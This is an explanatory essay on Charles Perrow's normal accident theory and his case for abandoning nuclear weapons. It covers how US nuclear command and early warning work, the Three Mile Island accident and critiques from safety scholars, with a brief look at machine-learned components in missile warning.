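# Normal accident theory's case for abandoning nuclear weapons, and how AI in nuclear command bears on it

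## How nuclear command works and what a normal accident is

Normal accident theory explains why some technologies have serious accidents no matter how carefully people design and run them. The American sociologist Charles Perrow set it out in *Normal Accidents* (1984, reissued in 1999), which grew out of his study of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. Perrow traced these accidents to interactions among a system's parts, whereas investigators usually look for a bad part or a careless worker. He concluded that society should abandon a few technologies, including nuclear weapons.

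Nuclear command is the collection of people, sensors, computers, communications and procedures that warn of an attack, support the decision about a response and carry orders to the weapons. The US military calls it nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. By some estimates, the American version has about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The Pentagon is replacing many of them, which makes artificial intelligence a practical question, because software that learns from data could be added at several points in the system.

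### From sensor to launch crew

The chain begins with satellites whose infrared sensors detect the heat of a large rocket engine, anywhere on Earth, almost as soon as it fires. Ground stations pass the data to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon, and Strategic Command in Nebraska, which runs the nuclear forces. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study of launch authority for the Federation of American Scientists, describes the process from there.

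Duty teams at NORAD and Strategic Command judge how confident they are that an attack is under way and report to their commanders. They also look for radar confirmation of the satellite warning. Five radar sites, from Greenland to California, can detect an intercontinental missile in mid-flight, roughly ten minutes after launch. The official term for this check is "dual phenomenology", which means using two independent sources that rely on different physical principles. Whatever causes a false alarm from the satellites is then unlikely to cause one from the radars.

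If confidence is high enough, officers open an emergency conference and bring in increasingly senior people. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that the process normally moves up the ranks, but that in a massive surprise attack the president would probably join at once. Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and no adviser can veto the order. A military aide who is always nearby carries a briefcase with communications equipment and a list of prepared strikes. To give an order, the president proves his identity with a code printed on a card. The Pentagon's command center then turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which it can send within a minute.

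Launch crews compare the codes in the launch order with codes from their safes. Land-based missiles can fire as little as two minutes after the order arrives, while submarines need about fifteen. Nobody can recall or disarm either type of missile after launch.

The time available for a response depends on where the attacker launches its missiles. According to a separate Congressional Research Service paper on launch authority, a missile launched from Russian territory would arrive in around 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the American coast in perhaps half that. Sending the order and firing the land-based missiles takes three minutes in total. In a submarine attack, that leaves at most twelve minutes to detect the missiles, assess the threat, confer and decide. Some analysts estimate that even in the 30-minute case, the president would personally have less than ten minutes.

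### Launch on warning, and the always/never demand

These deadlines apply only to a government that wants to launch its missiles before it is hit. Launch on warning means firing after sensors report an attack but before enemy warheads land. The United States keeps that option open mostly because its land-based missiles sit in fixed silos and would survive a large attack only if launched before the warheads landed. Command centers are vulnerable too. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) lists the possible loss of forces or of command among the circumstances in which a president might need to act promptly.

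A president can always wait, as defenders of the option point out. Bombers can take off early, and submarines at sea would probably survive, so a president who doubted the warning could rely on them to retaliate later. But if the attack were real, waiting would probably mean losing the missiles in the silos. William Perry, a former defense secretary, and Tom Collina, whom Knight-Boyle quotes, think this prospect pushes a president toward launching. Even if it doesn't, the option creates a deadline that may pass before better information arrives.

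Governments need nuclear command to be secure as well as fast. The Defense Department says the system must ensure authorized use of the weapons and prevent accidental or unauthorized use, theft and loss of control. Specialists call this "always/never" because the weapons must always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise. These requirements conflict because a lock that stops a rogue officer may also delay one following a genuine order, and each backup route for genuine orders is another that engineers must protect against false ones.

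The launch procedure in the missile fields reflects both demands. A squadron of 50 missiles has five crews of two officers. Both officers in a crew must turn their keys at the same moment, which guards against one person acting alone. But two of the five crews are enough to launch, so the missiles would still launch if all six officers in the other three crews refused.

Knight-Boyle considers a launch without a presidential order extremely unlikely. But the locks and codes don't protect against a genuine order based on a mistaken warning, so an accident in nuclear command could happen even if every crew did its job correctly. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told her that confidence in a warning can be very high but is almost never absolute.

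### Three Mile Island

Perrow uses the terms "system accident" and "normal accident" for an accident in which several failures interact in a way nobody anticipated. His main example was Three Mile Island. In that type of reactor, high-pressure water carries heat from the core to steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water, and the steam drives the turbine. The pressurizer, a tank with steam in its upper part, keeps the reactor water at a steady pressure.

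The President's Commission's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island* (1979) reconstructs the morning of March 28 almost second by second. Four things went wrong:

1. Just after 4 a.m. the pumps feeding the steam generators stopped, probably because water had leaked into the air system that controlled some valves.
2. Emergency pumps started, but a closed valve on each of the two emergency lines kept their water from getting through.
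3. The reactor water heated up and expanded, and a relief valve on the pressurizer opened to let off pressure, as its designers intended. Thirteen seconds into the accident it should have closed. It stuck open.
4. A light on the control panel showed that the power holding the relief valve open had gone off. The operators took this to mean that the valve had shut.

Any one of these failures alone would have been a minor problem. The plant's safety systems were built for a loss of the main pumps, and they shut down the turbine within two seconds and the reactor within eight. Closed emergency valves do no harm while the main pumps run, and the Commission found that even that morning, eight minutes without emergency water had no significant effect on the outcome. If a relief valve sticks open, operators can close a backup valve behind it. When a valve of the same kind stuck open at the Davis-Besse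 plant in Ohio in 1977, the crew found and bypassed it before the core was damaged, although it helped that the reactor was running at about nine percent of capacity. The light gave a correct reading whenever the relief valve worked. In his encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow writes that three of the four failures had happened before and that the staff would have handled each of them easily had it come alone.

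Together these failures gave the operators a coherent but mistaken picture. About a hundred alarms went off within minutes. Pressure in the reactor system was falling, which suggested a leak, but the water level in the pressurizer was rising, which suggested too much water. No instrument measured the level in the core directly. The closed emergency valves added to the confusion because the steam generators boiled dry, the reactor water grew hotter and the misleading level rose further. A hot drain pipe below the relief valve might have revealed the leak, but the valve had been leaking slightly for weeks and the staff were used to the pipe being hot.

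The operators had learned in training never to let the pressurizer fill completely, so when emergency pumps began forcing water into the reactor, the operators cut the flow back. Coolant kept escaping until someone closed the backup valve, two hours and 22 minutes after the relief valve had opened. More than half of the core melted, though the containment building held.

The Commission thought the falling pressure should have alerted the operators to a leak, and that the event would have been a minor inconvenience if they had left the emergency pumps running. It also blamed their training. Perrow disagreed in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), arguing that cutting the flow became an "error" only in hindsight. Experts at Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's manufacturer, had shared the operators' fear of overfilling. After the accident the company told its customers to keep the pumps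 on, and within months that instruction proved dangerous at another plant.

Perrow's claim that nobody could have foreseen the accident is harder to accept, and some of the evidence against it comes from his own article. In 1977 an engineer at another utility described almost the same sequence in a report, and after Davis-Besse the manufacturer's engineers wrote a memo urging a warning to other plants. Nobody had made a decision on the memo by March 1979. Perrow replies that such warnings stand out only afterward, since utilities were sending the regulator some 2,000 incident reports a year. That seems a fair defense of the operators, but it supports a narrower claim than his, that a danger known to somebody in an industry may still be unknown to the operators when it occurs.

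### Complexity, coupling and the ordinary accident

Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because their possibility is inherent in the system's design, however rarely they happen. He writes in the book, "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once."

Most accidents are simpler, and Perrow calls them component failure accidents. One part fails, and the consequences are ones an engineer could have predicted. When a dam breaks, people may be unable to stop the water, but they understand what is happening. The distinction depends on an accident's cause, not its size. Perrow does not count the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India as a system accident, although by his figures it killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people, because he thought large, avoidable mistakes had caused it.

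Two properties make a system prone to normal accidents. The first, interactive complexity, is the degree to which its parts can affect each other in unplanned, hidden or poorly understood ways. Perrow's example is a morning on which someone misses a job interview. A mishap with the coffee pot makes him late, he locks his keys in the apartment, he has lent out the spare, the neighbor's car has a dead generator, and the bus drivers are on strike. Each problem had a backup. Nobody planning the day would have connected the neighbor's generator with a bus strike, but that morning the generator mattered because the buses weren't running. A sophisticated system isn't necessarily complex in this sense. Perrow classes building fighter aircraft as linear, despite its difficulty, because the steps follow a visible order, and he classes universities as complex.

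Tight coupling means there is little slack between steps, so a disturbance spreads before anyone can stop it. A traveler with five minutes to change trains, and no later train, has a tightly coupled journey because a short delay on the first leg ruins the whole trip. In tightly coupled systems, steps cannot be delayed or reordered, there is usually only one way to reach the goal, and the only safety margins are those that designers planned in advance. A dam is tightly coupled but not complex, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, because it can find a substitute for an absent teacher or put off a bad decision. Perrow expects system accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled.

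### What a learned component is

Computers already do part of the work of nuclear command. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes current early-warning systems as semi-automated, with human operators interpreting the incoming data. In conventional software, designers write the rules. A program that screens radar tracks might discard every object below a certain speed and altitude, and an engineer who dislikes that rule can find it in the code and change it.

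A learned component is software whose behavior comes from training on data. For the same screening task, developers could collect past tracks, label each one as a missile or something else, and let an automatic procedure adjust many numbers until the software's outputs match the labels. Agahi reports that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks by using features such as an object's speed, shape and altitude. Developers can measure how often a component like this is right on test cases, but they cannot fully specify in advance what it will do with every input. It may misjudge an object unlike anything in its training data without any outward sign of trouble. Programmed software also fails on cases its designers overlooked, but engineers can usually trace the fault to a rule somebody wrote. With a learned component,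 there may be no such rule. No country has ever suffered a large nuclear missile attack, so any examples of one used to train early-warning software have to come from tests, exercises and simulations.

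## Why Perrow put nuclear weapons among the systems to abandon

Perrow's case for giving up nuclear weapons does not depend on software, learned or programmed. He starts from a general claim about hazardous systems and adds two judgments, one about the harm an accident could do and one about the cost of going without. Written out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

1. Any part of a system that people design, build and run can fail. The parts include the design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and environment.
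2. If the system is interactively complex, some failures will eventually combine in a way nobody anticipated, and for a critical period the operators will not understand what is happening.
3. If the system is also tightly coupled, the trouble will spread before anyone can stop it.
4. Extra safeguards cannot remove this danger, because engineers design them for failures they have thought of, and each one adds complexity.
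5. Nuclear weapons systems are both interactively complex and tightly coupled.
6. An accident with nuclear weapons could kill vast numbers of bystanders and harm people not yet born.
7. Society could do without nuclear weapons at a cost that is low compared with that danger.

Therefore, society should abandon nuclear weapons.

If the first five premises are true, a serious accident will happen eventually, though perhaps not for a very long time. People accept serious accidents in many technologies they want to keep, so an eventual accident is not by itself a reason to give up nuclear weapons. Perrow's recommendation depends on his judgments about harm and cost, for which he gave much less evidence.

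Perrow's claim about safeguards challenges ordinary engineering practice, in which the usual response to an accident is to add another alarm or backup. One of his cases is the Fermi reactor near Detroit, which Dick Piccard (2011) summarizes for a university course in *Book Review Normal Accidents*. A safety committee had insisted on adding zirconium sheet metal as a safety device, and the addition never appeared on the blueprints. The coolant tore a piece loose, which then blocked the coolant's path, and part of the core melted. The publisher's page for Perrow's *Normal Accidents* adds Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. These cases show that a safeguard can start an accident, but not that safeguards cause more accidents than they prevent, because there are few records of the times a safeguard worked.

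### The marks of complexity and coupling

Perrow identifies complex systems by eight features and tightly coupled systems by six. In *Accidents, Normal* he pairs each feature with its opposite, and the table below restates the pairs in plainer words.

| Property | Mark | Opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Unrelated parts sit close together | Parts are spread out |
| Complexity | Common-mode connections: one part serves several others | Each connection has one purpose |
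| Complexity | Subsystems are linked to each other | Subsystems are separate |
| Complexity | Substitutes are hard to find | Substitutes are easy to find |
| Complexity | Feedback loops | Few feedback loops |
| Complexity | Many controls, which affect each other | Single-purpose controls, kept apart |
| Complexity | Operators get information indirectly | Operators get information directly |
| Complexity | People understand some processes poorly | People understand the processes well |
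| Tight coupling | Steps cannot wait | Steps can wait |
| Tight coupling | The order of steps is fixed | The order can change |
| Tight coupling | One way to reach the goal | Several ways to reach it |
| Tight coupling | Little slack in supplies, equipment or staff | Slack to spare |
| Tight coupling | Backups exist only where designers planned them | Backups may turn up by luck |
| Tight coupling | Few substitutes, all planned in advance | People can improvise substitutes |

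Common-mode connections often exist to save money. A chemical plant may save fuel by using waste heat from one process to warm another, but if the heat exchanger fails, it disrupts both processes at once and the operators face two sets of symptoms mixed together. The misleading valve light at Three Mile Island is an example of indirect information.

Nuclear command has several of these features. Officers learn of a missile launch indirectly, from heat and radar echoes, and nobody can check their understanding against experience of a real attack. If a president wants to launch before enemy warheads land, the steps must follow a fixed order without delay. By contrast, the rule that radar should confirm a satellite warning is meant to prevent a single cause from fooling both kinds of sensor.

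Perrow combined the two properties in a chart. Interactions run from linear on the left to complex on the right, and coupling runs from loose at the bottom to tight at the top. Nuclear power plants are near the top right corner, dams are near the top left, universities are at the bottom right and the post office is at the bottom left. Perrow put both entries that concern nuclear weapons, "nuclear weapons accidents" and "military early warning", in the complex and tightly coupled quarter. That quarter also includes chemical plants, aircraft, space missions and recombinant DNA research, which joins genetic material from different organisms.

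The lines between the quarters of Perrow's chart matter less than they seem to. In the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, he warns that complexity and coupling are matters of degree, and that most interactions in even the most complex system are planned and visible.

### Why a little more complexity matters

Perrow thought the difference between a safe system and a dangerous one could be small. According to Piccard, he suggested that perhaps 90 percent of interactions are linear in the systems most prone to system accidents, compared with 99 percent in others. This difference matters because a system accident needs a combination of failures, and the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of failures that can combine.

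As an invented example, suppose two systems each have 1,000 interactions among their parts. In the first, 1 percent are complex, giving 10 complex interactions and 45 possible pairs of them. In the second, 10 percent are complex, giving 100 complex interactions and 4,950 possible pairs. (With n complex interactions, the number of pairs is n(n − 1)/2.) The second system has ten times as many complex interactions but 110 times as many pairs. If one pair in a thousand were dangerous, the first system would probably have no dangerous pairs and the second about five.

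The gap widens when it takes more failures to cause an accident, as it did at Three Mile Island. Ten complex interactions can form 210 groups of four, while a hundred can form about 3.9 million, too many for any team to review. These figures are illustrative and are not estimates for any real system. They also don't measure the probability of disaster, since most combinations are harmless and many could never occur.

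System accidents appear to be uncommon. Piccard gives Perrow's estimates for American nuclear power, where utilities filed roughly 3,000 event reports a year. Perrow thought about a tenth of the events were serious enough to count as accidents, and that perhaps 5 to 10 percent of those were system accidents, or 15 to 30 a year. As far as Piccard knew, no accident at an American nuclear plant had harmed anyone except people working there. So even in a system near the corner of the chart, most system accidents are not catastrophes.

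### Central control and local judgment

Perrow argues that better management would not solve the problem, because complexity and tight coupling call for opposite kinds of management. In a tightly coupled system, events move fast and one operator's improvisation can disrupt everyone else's work, so the people at the top, who alone see the whole system, must set the procedures and expect obedience. In a complex system, the first signs of trouble are small and strange, and the operators on the spot are the most likely to make sense of them, so they need the freedom to depart from the manual. A system with both properties needs operators who follow orders but also use their own judgment, and Perrow writes of this conflict that "we could not find a way to have both".

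Perrow thought that designers and managers usually chose central control, partly because they preferred to hold the power themselves. But he also found that quick, centralized responses to failures had advantages. In chemical plants, operators overrode the automatic controls and shut down sections by hand, which let them uncouple one part of the plant from the rest. Perrow also mentioned strict, authoritarian organization as a possible remedy for risky systems, but he doubted that it would be benign.

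Project Mercury, the early American program that put single astronauts into space, had the same conflict. Engineers at first designed the capsule so that its passenger had almost nothing to do, and a chimpanzee named Ham flew in it before Alan Shepard did. Shepard could work some small thrusters and press an abort button, and the engineers could have automated the button too. Some people argued that leaving the astronaut out would be safer and cheaper, and much of the craft's complexity came from keeping a person alive and bringing him home. Removing the astronaut would have simplified the system, but nobody would have been on board to deal with a failure the designers had missed.

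In American nuclear command, the president alone decides whether to launch, although the duty teams who study the sensor data are better placed to notice something odd about a warning. Giving those teams a veto would add local judgment but reduce the speed and presidential control that the system is designed to provide.

### The second chart

Perrow used a second chart to decide what society should do about each technology. The horizontal axis is net catastrophic potential, meaning the harm that accidents of every kind could do. It includes component failure accidents as well as system accidents, so a simple technology can score badly. The vertical axis is the cost of alternatives, or what society would lose by replacing the technology or doing without it. Curves divide the chart into three regions:

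- *Abandon.* The potential for catastrophe is high and alternatives are cheap. Perrow put nuclear power and nuclear weapons here.
- *Restrict.* The danger is somewhat lower, or alternatives cost more. Some marine transport and recombinant DNA research are in this region.
- *Tolerate and improve.* The danger is low, or alternatives are very expensive, or both. Perrow's examples include chemical plants, air traffic control, mining and highway safety.

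Perrow judged catastrophic potential by who would be hurt as well as how many. He distinguished four groups: operators, users (such as passengers), bystanders, and future generations, whom radiation or toxic chemicals might harm before or after birth. Operators usually know something about the risk and are paid to take it, unlike most bystanders. Future generations bear much of the burden and receive no benefit.

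A 1985 review of *Normal Accidents* in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law* quotes Perrow's method at length. Perrow left operators out of the count. For passengers, he treated more than 100 deaths as a catastrophe and added that a threshold of 200 would not change the analysis. For bystanders and future generations, he ranked nuclear power plants, nuclear weapons and DNA accidents as the worst. Chemical plants and ships with dangerous cargoes came next, with likely deaths in the hundreds rather than the thousands or millions.

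Comparing the two charts shows how little complexity and coupling settle by themselves.

| Technology | Interactions and coupling | Possible harm to bystanders and future generations | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power plants | Complex, tight | Very large | Abandon |
| Nuclear weapons | Complex, tight | Very large | Abandon |
| Recombinant DNA research | Complex, tight | Very large | Restrict |
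| Marine transport | Linear, tight | Usually hundreds of deaths | Restrict some of it |
| Chemical plants | Complex, tight | Usually hundreds of deaths | Tolerate and improve |

Perrow put nuclear weapons in the "abandon" region largely because he thought society would lose little by giving them up. He would keep chemical plants, which are also complex and tightly coupled. He does say they are "not extremely high" on either property, but being less complex than nuclear plants doesn't fully explain their milder verdict, because marine transport is more linear than chemical production and gets a stricter one. DNA research is a clearer example. Perrow put it in the same quarter of the first chart as nuclear weapons and in the same top group for possible harm, yet he recommended only restrictions, presumably because he expected large benefits from it.

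That judgment is the weakest part of the argument. Perrow admitted that his weighing of these factors was "impressionistic". He wrote that no "technological imperative" requires society to have nuclear power or nuclear weapons. He named replacements for nuclear power, such as solar energy and safer coal plants. He accepted that closing nuclear plants would cause "serious" economic disruption, though perhaps less than an accident that contaminated a populated area. The law journal's reviewer called his treatment of the economic consequences "vague and superficial".

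The reviewer also objected that Perrow had excluded ordinary pollution from his count of victims. If coal replaces nuclear power, the people harmed by its smoke are not counted as accident victims, so coal looks safer than it is. Similarly, if disarmament made a deliberate war more likely, the deaths in that war would not count as accidents and could affect the verdict only by raising the cost of alternatives. Perrow seems to have seen some of this danger. He listed unilateral nuclear disarmament among proposals that he said involved "substantial risks", and called it a "risky venture" that might reduce nuclear accidents and help the economy. That description is hard to reconcile with a low cost of alternatives, unless the accidents disarmament would prevent are much worse than the risks it would create. That depends on how much nuclear weapons help prevent war, which neither chart can measure.

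### Accidents with the weapons or war by false alarm

Nuclear weapons could cause an accidental catastrophe in two ways. A weapon might explode or scatter radioactive material while people are storing, moving or maintaining it, for example when a bomber carrying it crashes. Or a government might start a war because its sensors falsely indicated an attack. The difference matters for AI in nuclear command because software that screens radar tracks can change the likelihood of a false alarm but not of a bomber crash.

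Perrow discusses nuclear weapons in a chapter that also covers space missions and DNA research. His first chart has separate entries for two dangers, weapons accidents and early warning. His second chart has a single entry for nuclear weapons, so his recommendation to abandon them could be based on either danger or both.

Perrow's account of early warning is more favorable than his verdict on nuclear weapons suggests. *Normal Accident Theory* (iang, 2004), a post on a blog about financial software, quotes the software developer Dan Bricklin as saying that Perrow used early warning as an example of independent, redundant systems that give operators a lot of information. In the early 1980s the sensors produced several false alarms a day, mostly from weather or birds. Officers dismissed most of them quickly by checking the satellites' reports against other sensors and considering what the Soviet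 Union was doing at the time.

Frequent practice also helped. Perrow writes that with so many warnings, the system "probably has its responses worked out quite well". The operators at Three Mile Island had no such practice with the combination of failures they faced. People who handle unusual readings every day learn what a harmless one looks like and whom to call. They may also come to expect every alarm to be false, which would be a problem in a real attack but makes an accidental war less likely.

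One weakness Perrow found was that, during the false alarms of 1980, NORAD's staff could not see what messages their own equipment was sending to other command posts. He compared this with the misleading light at Three Mile Island. Bricklin's summary also mentions that the Soviet side might be reacting to its own false alarms or to what it saw the Americans doing. In that case, American officers could not use Soviet behavior as an independent check on a warning. An American precaution could prompt a Soviet one, which the officers might then take as evidence that the original warning was real. This is one of the kinds of feedback loop on Perrow's list, and it connects two systems whose operators cannot inspect each other's equipment.

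These passages suggest that Perrow wanted to abandon nuclear weapons more because of accidents with the weapons themselves than because a false alarm could start a war. But he also put early warning among the complex, tightly coupled systems, which shows that he did not consider it safe. Later writers have applied the theory to false alarms more directly. In *A Limit to Safety*, a 2014 paper for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, John Borrie uses the theory to question how far anyone can manage the risks in the systems that put nuclear weapons on alert and control their launch.

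Perrow's later work gives a reason to worry more about false alarms than he seems to have. He argued in *Accidents, Normal* that disasters like the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal are rare, even though hundreds of chemical plants could cause one, because a leak becomes a catastrophe only if several other things also go wrong. The wind must blow toward a town, for instance, and the people there must have no warning. The US government counted 17 chemical releases in 20 years that were potentially as deadly as Bhopal's, but the other conditions did not occur in any of them. Such luck could also limit the harm from a weapons accident, which might happen far from a city. It could do much less after a launch prompted by a false alarm, because the missiles are already aimed at their targets and nobody can recall them.

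### From "abandon" to "redesign" and back

In 1984 Perrow recommended abandoning nuclear weapons. The 1999 edition of his book ends with a passage, which the internet research center CAIDA quotes in *normal accidents*, on the signals that catastrophes send. He sums these up as instructions to abandon some systems, redesign others whatever the short-run cost, and regulate others even though regulation is imperfect. Because elites built these systems, he argues, people can also change or abandon them. These three instructions roughly match the regions of the second chart, although "redesign" demands more than "restrict".

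Perrow's wording in *Accidents, Normal* (2001) is more flexible. He says society should abandon the systems with the greatest catastrophic potential, scale them back sharply, or redesign them completely to be more linear and more loosely coupled. Later in the article he lists nuclear weapons with nuclear plants, chemical plants, shipping and genetic engineering, and suggests policies for the whole group. Governments could make operators pay the full cost of accidents, reduce the scale of operations, uncouple parts that don't need to be together, or move hazards away from cities, and he ends the list with "even shutting some down."

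Perrow had reasons to take redesign seriously. Engineers and managers had already made some systems safer in the way his theory recommends. Air traffic control became less tightly coupled after new rules and technology kept aircraft farther apart, and the parts of a jet engine interact more simply than those of the piston engine it replaced. The turn of the year 2000 also reassured him. Many people had feared that old software would misread the date and cause failures around the world, but although many computers did fail, the failures stayed isolated. Perrow took this as evidence that the theory fits single, tightly connected systems best, and that the links between such systems may be loose. Nuclear command could have some of this looseness because it has many separate sensors, computers and command posts, except where a launch deadline forces them to act together.

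A decade later he was less flexible again. After the 2011 disaster at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, Perrow (2011) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that regulation, design and training can always do more to prevent serious accidents, but that some complex systems are "just too dangerous to exist" because no human effort could make them safe.

If engineers and governments could make a nuclear weapons system simple and slow enough, its dangers might no longer justify abandoning it. The case for abandonment therefore has to assume that no acceptable redesign would be enough. Perrow had a physical reason to believe this about nuclear power. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat for days after shutdown, so any design has to keep removing that heat, whatever else has failed. Nuclear weapons have no directly equivalent physical constraint. A missile's flight time is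 fixed, but the tightest deadlines in nuclear command come from plans for launch on warning, which governments can change.

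## Objections from safety theory and engineering

Perrow's judgments about harm and cost matter only if his account of accidents is right. Safety researchers have disputed it for decades, mostly with reactors, refineries and spacecraft in mind. Some find the theory too vague to test. Others think that good organizations or good engineers can prevent accidents that Perrow considered inevitable.

### Does the theory explain any accident?

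The sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued in *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999) that the theory applies to only a very small category of accidents, that its concepts are ill-defined, that it is wrong in some crucial respects and that it offers little to policymakers. He also thought that later attempts to widen the theory with ideas about power and interest groups had replaced it instead of extending it. By *Issues in safety science* (2014), he had concluded that the theory fails to explain any real accident.

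That verdict depends on Three Mile Island, Perrow's main example. Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?*, argues that it was not. He blames management failures, especially in communicating information, which also explain a wide variety of other disasters. He adds that this explanation serves Perrow's aim of taking the blame off the operators equally well.

The manufacturer's unheeded memo about the Davis-Besse incident fits Hopkins's explanation, which is compatible with that of normal accident theory. The operators had never heard of the danger because of poor communication, and they couldn't work it out from their instruments because the plant was too complex. Managers who fail to pass on a warning do less damage in a plant where the crew can see what is happening.

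Perrow would have accepted that system accidents are a small share of all accidents. In most industries, that is a good reason to spend the safety budget on preventing other kinds, but it is a weaker reason in nuclear command, where one accident could be catastrophic. Even there, a false warning could come from a single faulty part, and preventing that takes ordinary engineering.

### Could two analysts agree?

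Hopkins's complaint about definitions is more serious for nuclear weapons, because Perrow's argument depends on classifying them as complex and tightly coupled. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) quotes a footnote in which Perrow admitted part of the problem. He warned that he might have "inferred from a rough idea of the frequency of system accidents" where each industry belonged in his classification. If air traffic control had few accidents, he might have assumed that it couldn't be very complex and then looked for evidence of that. He thought a proper test would need new cases and stricter definitions.

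Nancy Leveson, the paper's lead author, is a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. She and her colleagues argue that the chart doesn't match accident rates. No nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash, while mining, which Perrow placed fairly low, has always been dangerous. They also point out that Perrow put manufacturing in the safest quarter, though oil refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. But he listed chemical plants separately, in the same quarter as nuclear weapons, so the example doesn't support their argument. They also count all accidents, while the chart covers only system accidents.

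They argue more convincingly that comparing accident rates is of little use unless the systems share a hazard. For example, a teddy bear factory could be as complex as a refinery and never explode.

Two analysts who placed nuclear command on the chart independently, without seeing the accident record, would probably agree that it is tightly coupled if both assumed a plan to launch on warning. An analyst who assumed the president would wait for the warheads to land would find much more slack in the same equipment.

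They would have more trouble agreeing about complexity. One might see the satellites and radars as separate sources that check each other, which is close to how Perrow described early warning. The other might call the network highly complex because the same command posts receive both kinds of data and Russian forces react to American ones. Both readings are consistent with Perrow, who listed the signs of complexity but didn't say how to weigh them or where to draw a system's boundaries.

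The best reply to this objection is that researchers have measured complexity in narrower settings. *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* (Sammarco, 2005) describes a study in which Frederick Wolf estimated how many different states an oil refinery could be in from its number of process units, pipes and connection points. Complex, tightly coupled refineries had more fires, explosions and accidental releases of hazardous material. *Normal accident theory validated* (Wolf, 2002) also reports a link between the resources available to 70 American refineries and their accidental releases from 1993 to 1997. Wolf suggests that tight coupling can result from budget decisions as well as from the industrial process, much as a policy of launch on warning tightens coupling in nuclear command.

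Sammarco drew computer systems as diagrams of parts and connections and tried out 15 measures of their complexity. One measure counts the independent paths through a diagram. For a simple diagram, that count is the number of connections minus the number of parts, plus two. Four parts in a line have three connections, so the count is 3 − 4 + 2 = 1. With seven connections among the same four parts, it is 7 − 4 + 2 = 5.

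Sammarco then had 32 people operate simpler and more complex versions of a simulated lighting system. They rated the complex versions less predictable, harder to observe and harder to use, and five of the 15 measures tracked these ratings. The experiment measured people's impressions rather than accidents, but it shows that analysts can define complexity before an accident happens.

Nobody could do a study like Wolf's of nuclear command, because only nine countries have nuclear weapons and they keep much of their command systems secret. An analyst could still use measures like Sammarco's to compare two designs for the same part of a command system.

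### What would count against the theory

Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, conclude that the theory cannot be refuted, for two reasons. First, a record without a normal accident does not rule out a future one. Second, whether an event counts as a normal accident depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary, and the analyst can often move that boundary to get either answer.

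A simple calculation shows how little we can infer about risk from a record without catastrophes. If a catastrophe has the same chance, p, each year, independently of other years, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ.

- If p is 10 percent, the chance of 80 clean years is about one in 4,600. A clean record since 1945 is therefore strong evidence against a danger that large.
- If p is 1 percent, the chance of 80 clean years is about 45 percent, so a clean record would be no surprise. Yet a catastrophe would be more likely than not within 69 years.

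Perrow's theory requires only that the probability of an accident be greater than zero, which no finite safety record can disprove. Silvast and Kelman would still teach the theory to people who design and run hazardous systems. They argue that society does not act as though the theory were true, even if it is a truism.

Evidence could contradict some of Perrow's more specific claims, however. One is that, among systems with the same hazard, the complex and tightly coupled ones have more accidents than the others. Wolf's data on refineries could have contradicted this claim but instead supported it.

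For a single system like nuclear command, the most useful evidence is what kept each near miss from becoming an accident. Perrow claims that safeguards cannot keep up with unforeseen combinations of failures. That claim would be weaker if a safeguard designed for the kind of failure that occurred nearly always prevented the accident, and stronger if an officer's hunch or lucky timing often did. Near misses prove little without this information, since, as Leveson and colleagues observe, the political scientist Scott Sagan's collection of near misses with nuclear weapons could show either how lucky people have been or how well the defenses work.

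### Organizations built not to fail

High reliability theory holds that well-designed and well-run organizations can operate hazardous technology with extremely few serious accidents. It began in the mid-1980s at the University of California, Berkeley, with Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others. Bourrier (2011) explains in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project* that the group had noticed some organizations doing dangerous work much more safely than expected. The group studied American air traffic control, a California power company and two Navy aircraft carriers.

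High reliability theory holds that an organization can combine central control with local judgment, which Perrow says is impossible. According to Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, reliable organizations centralize the premises of decisions so that people on the spot can make the decisions themselves. For example, training and shared goals can lead people working separately to make similar choices.

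The blog post *High reliability organizations* lists the conditions of high reliability theory, as Sagan summarized them before testing that theory and normal accident theory against the American nuclear record. Nuclear command can meet some of these conditions.

| Condition | Can nuclear command meet it? |
|---|---|
| Leaders give safety a high priority | Partly, because the weapons must also always work on order |
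| Backup equipment, people and channels | Yes, with separate sensors and several command posts |
| People closest to a danger can act on it | Partly, because duty teams assess warnings but only the president decides |
| A strong safety culture and constant training | Yes, in principle |
| Learning from accidents and near misses | Yes for false alarms, but nobody has experience of a large attack |
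| Simulating possible failures | Yes, for failures that somebody has imagined |

Local authority is harder to arrange in nuclear command than on an aircraft carrier, where even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. Leveson and colleagues explain that this works on a carrier because sailors can only call off a landing, and an aircraft that flies on is almost always safe. In nuclear command, holding fire is safe if the warning is false, but if the attack is real, the country may lose its land-based missiles. A government that planned to absorb an attack before responding would be closer to the carrier's position, because its officers would risk less by dismissing a doubtful warning.

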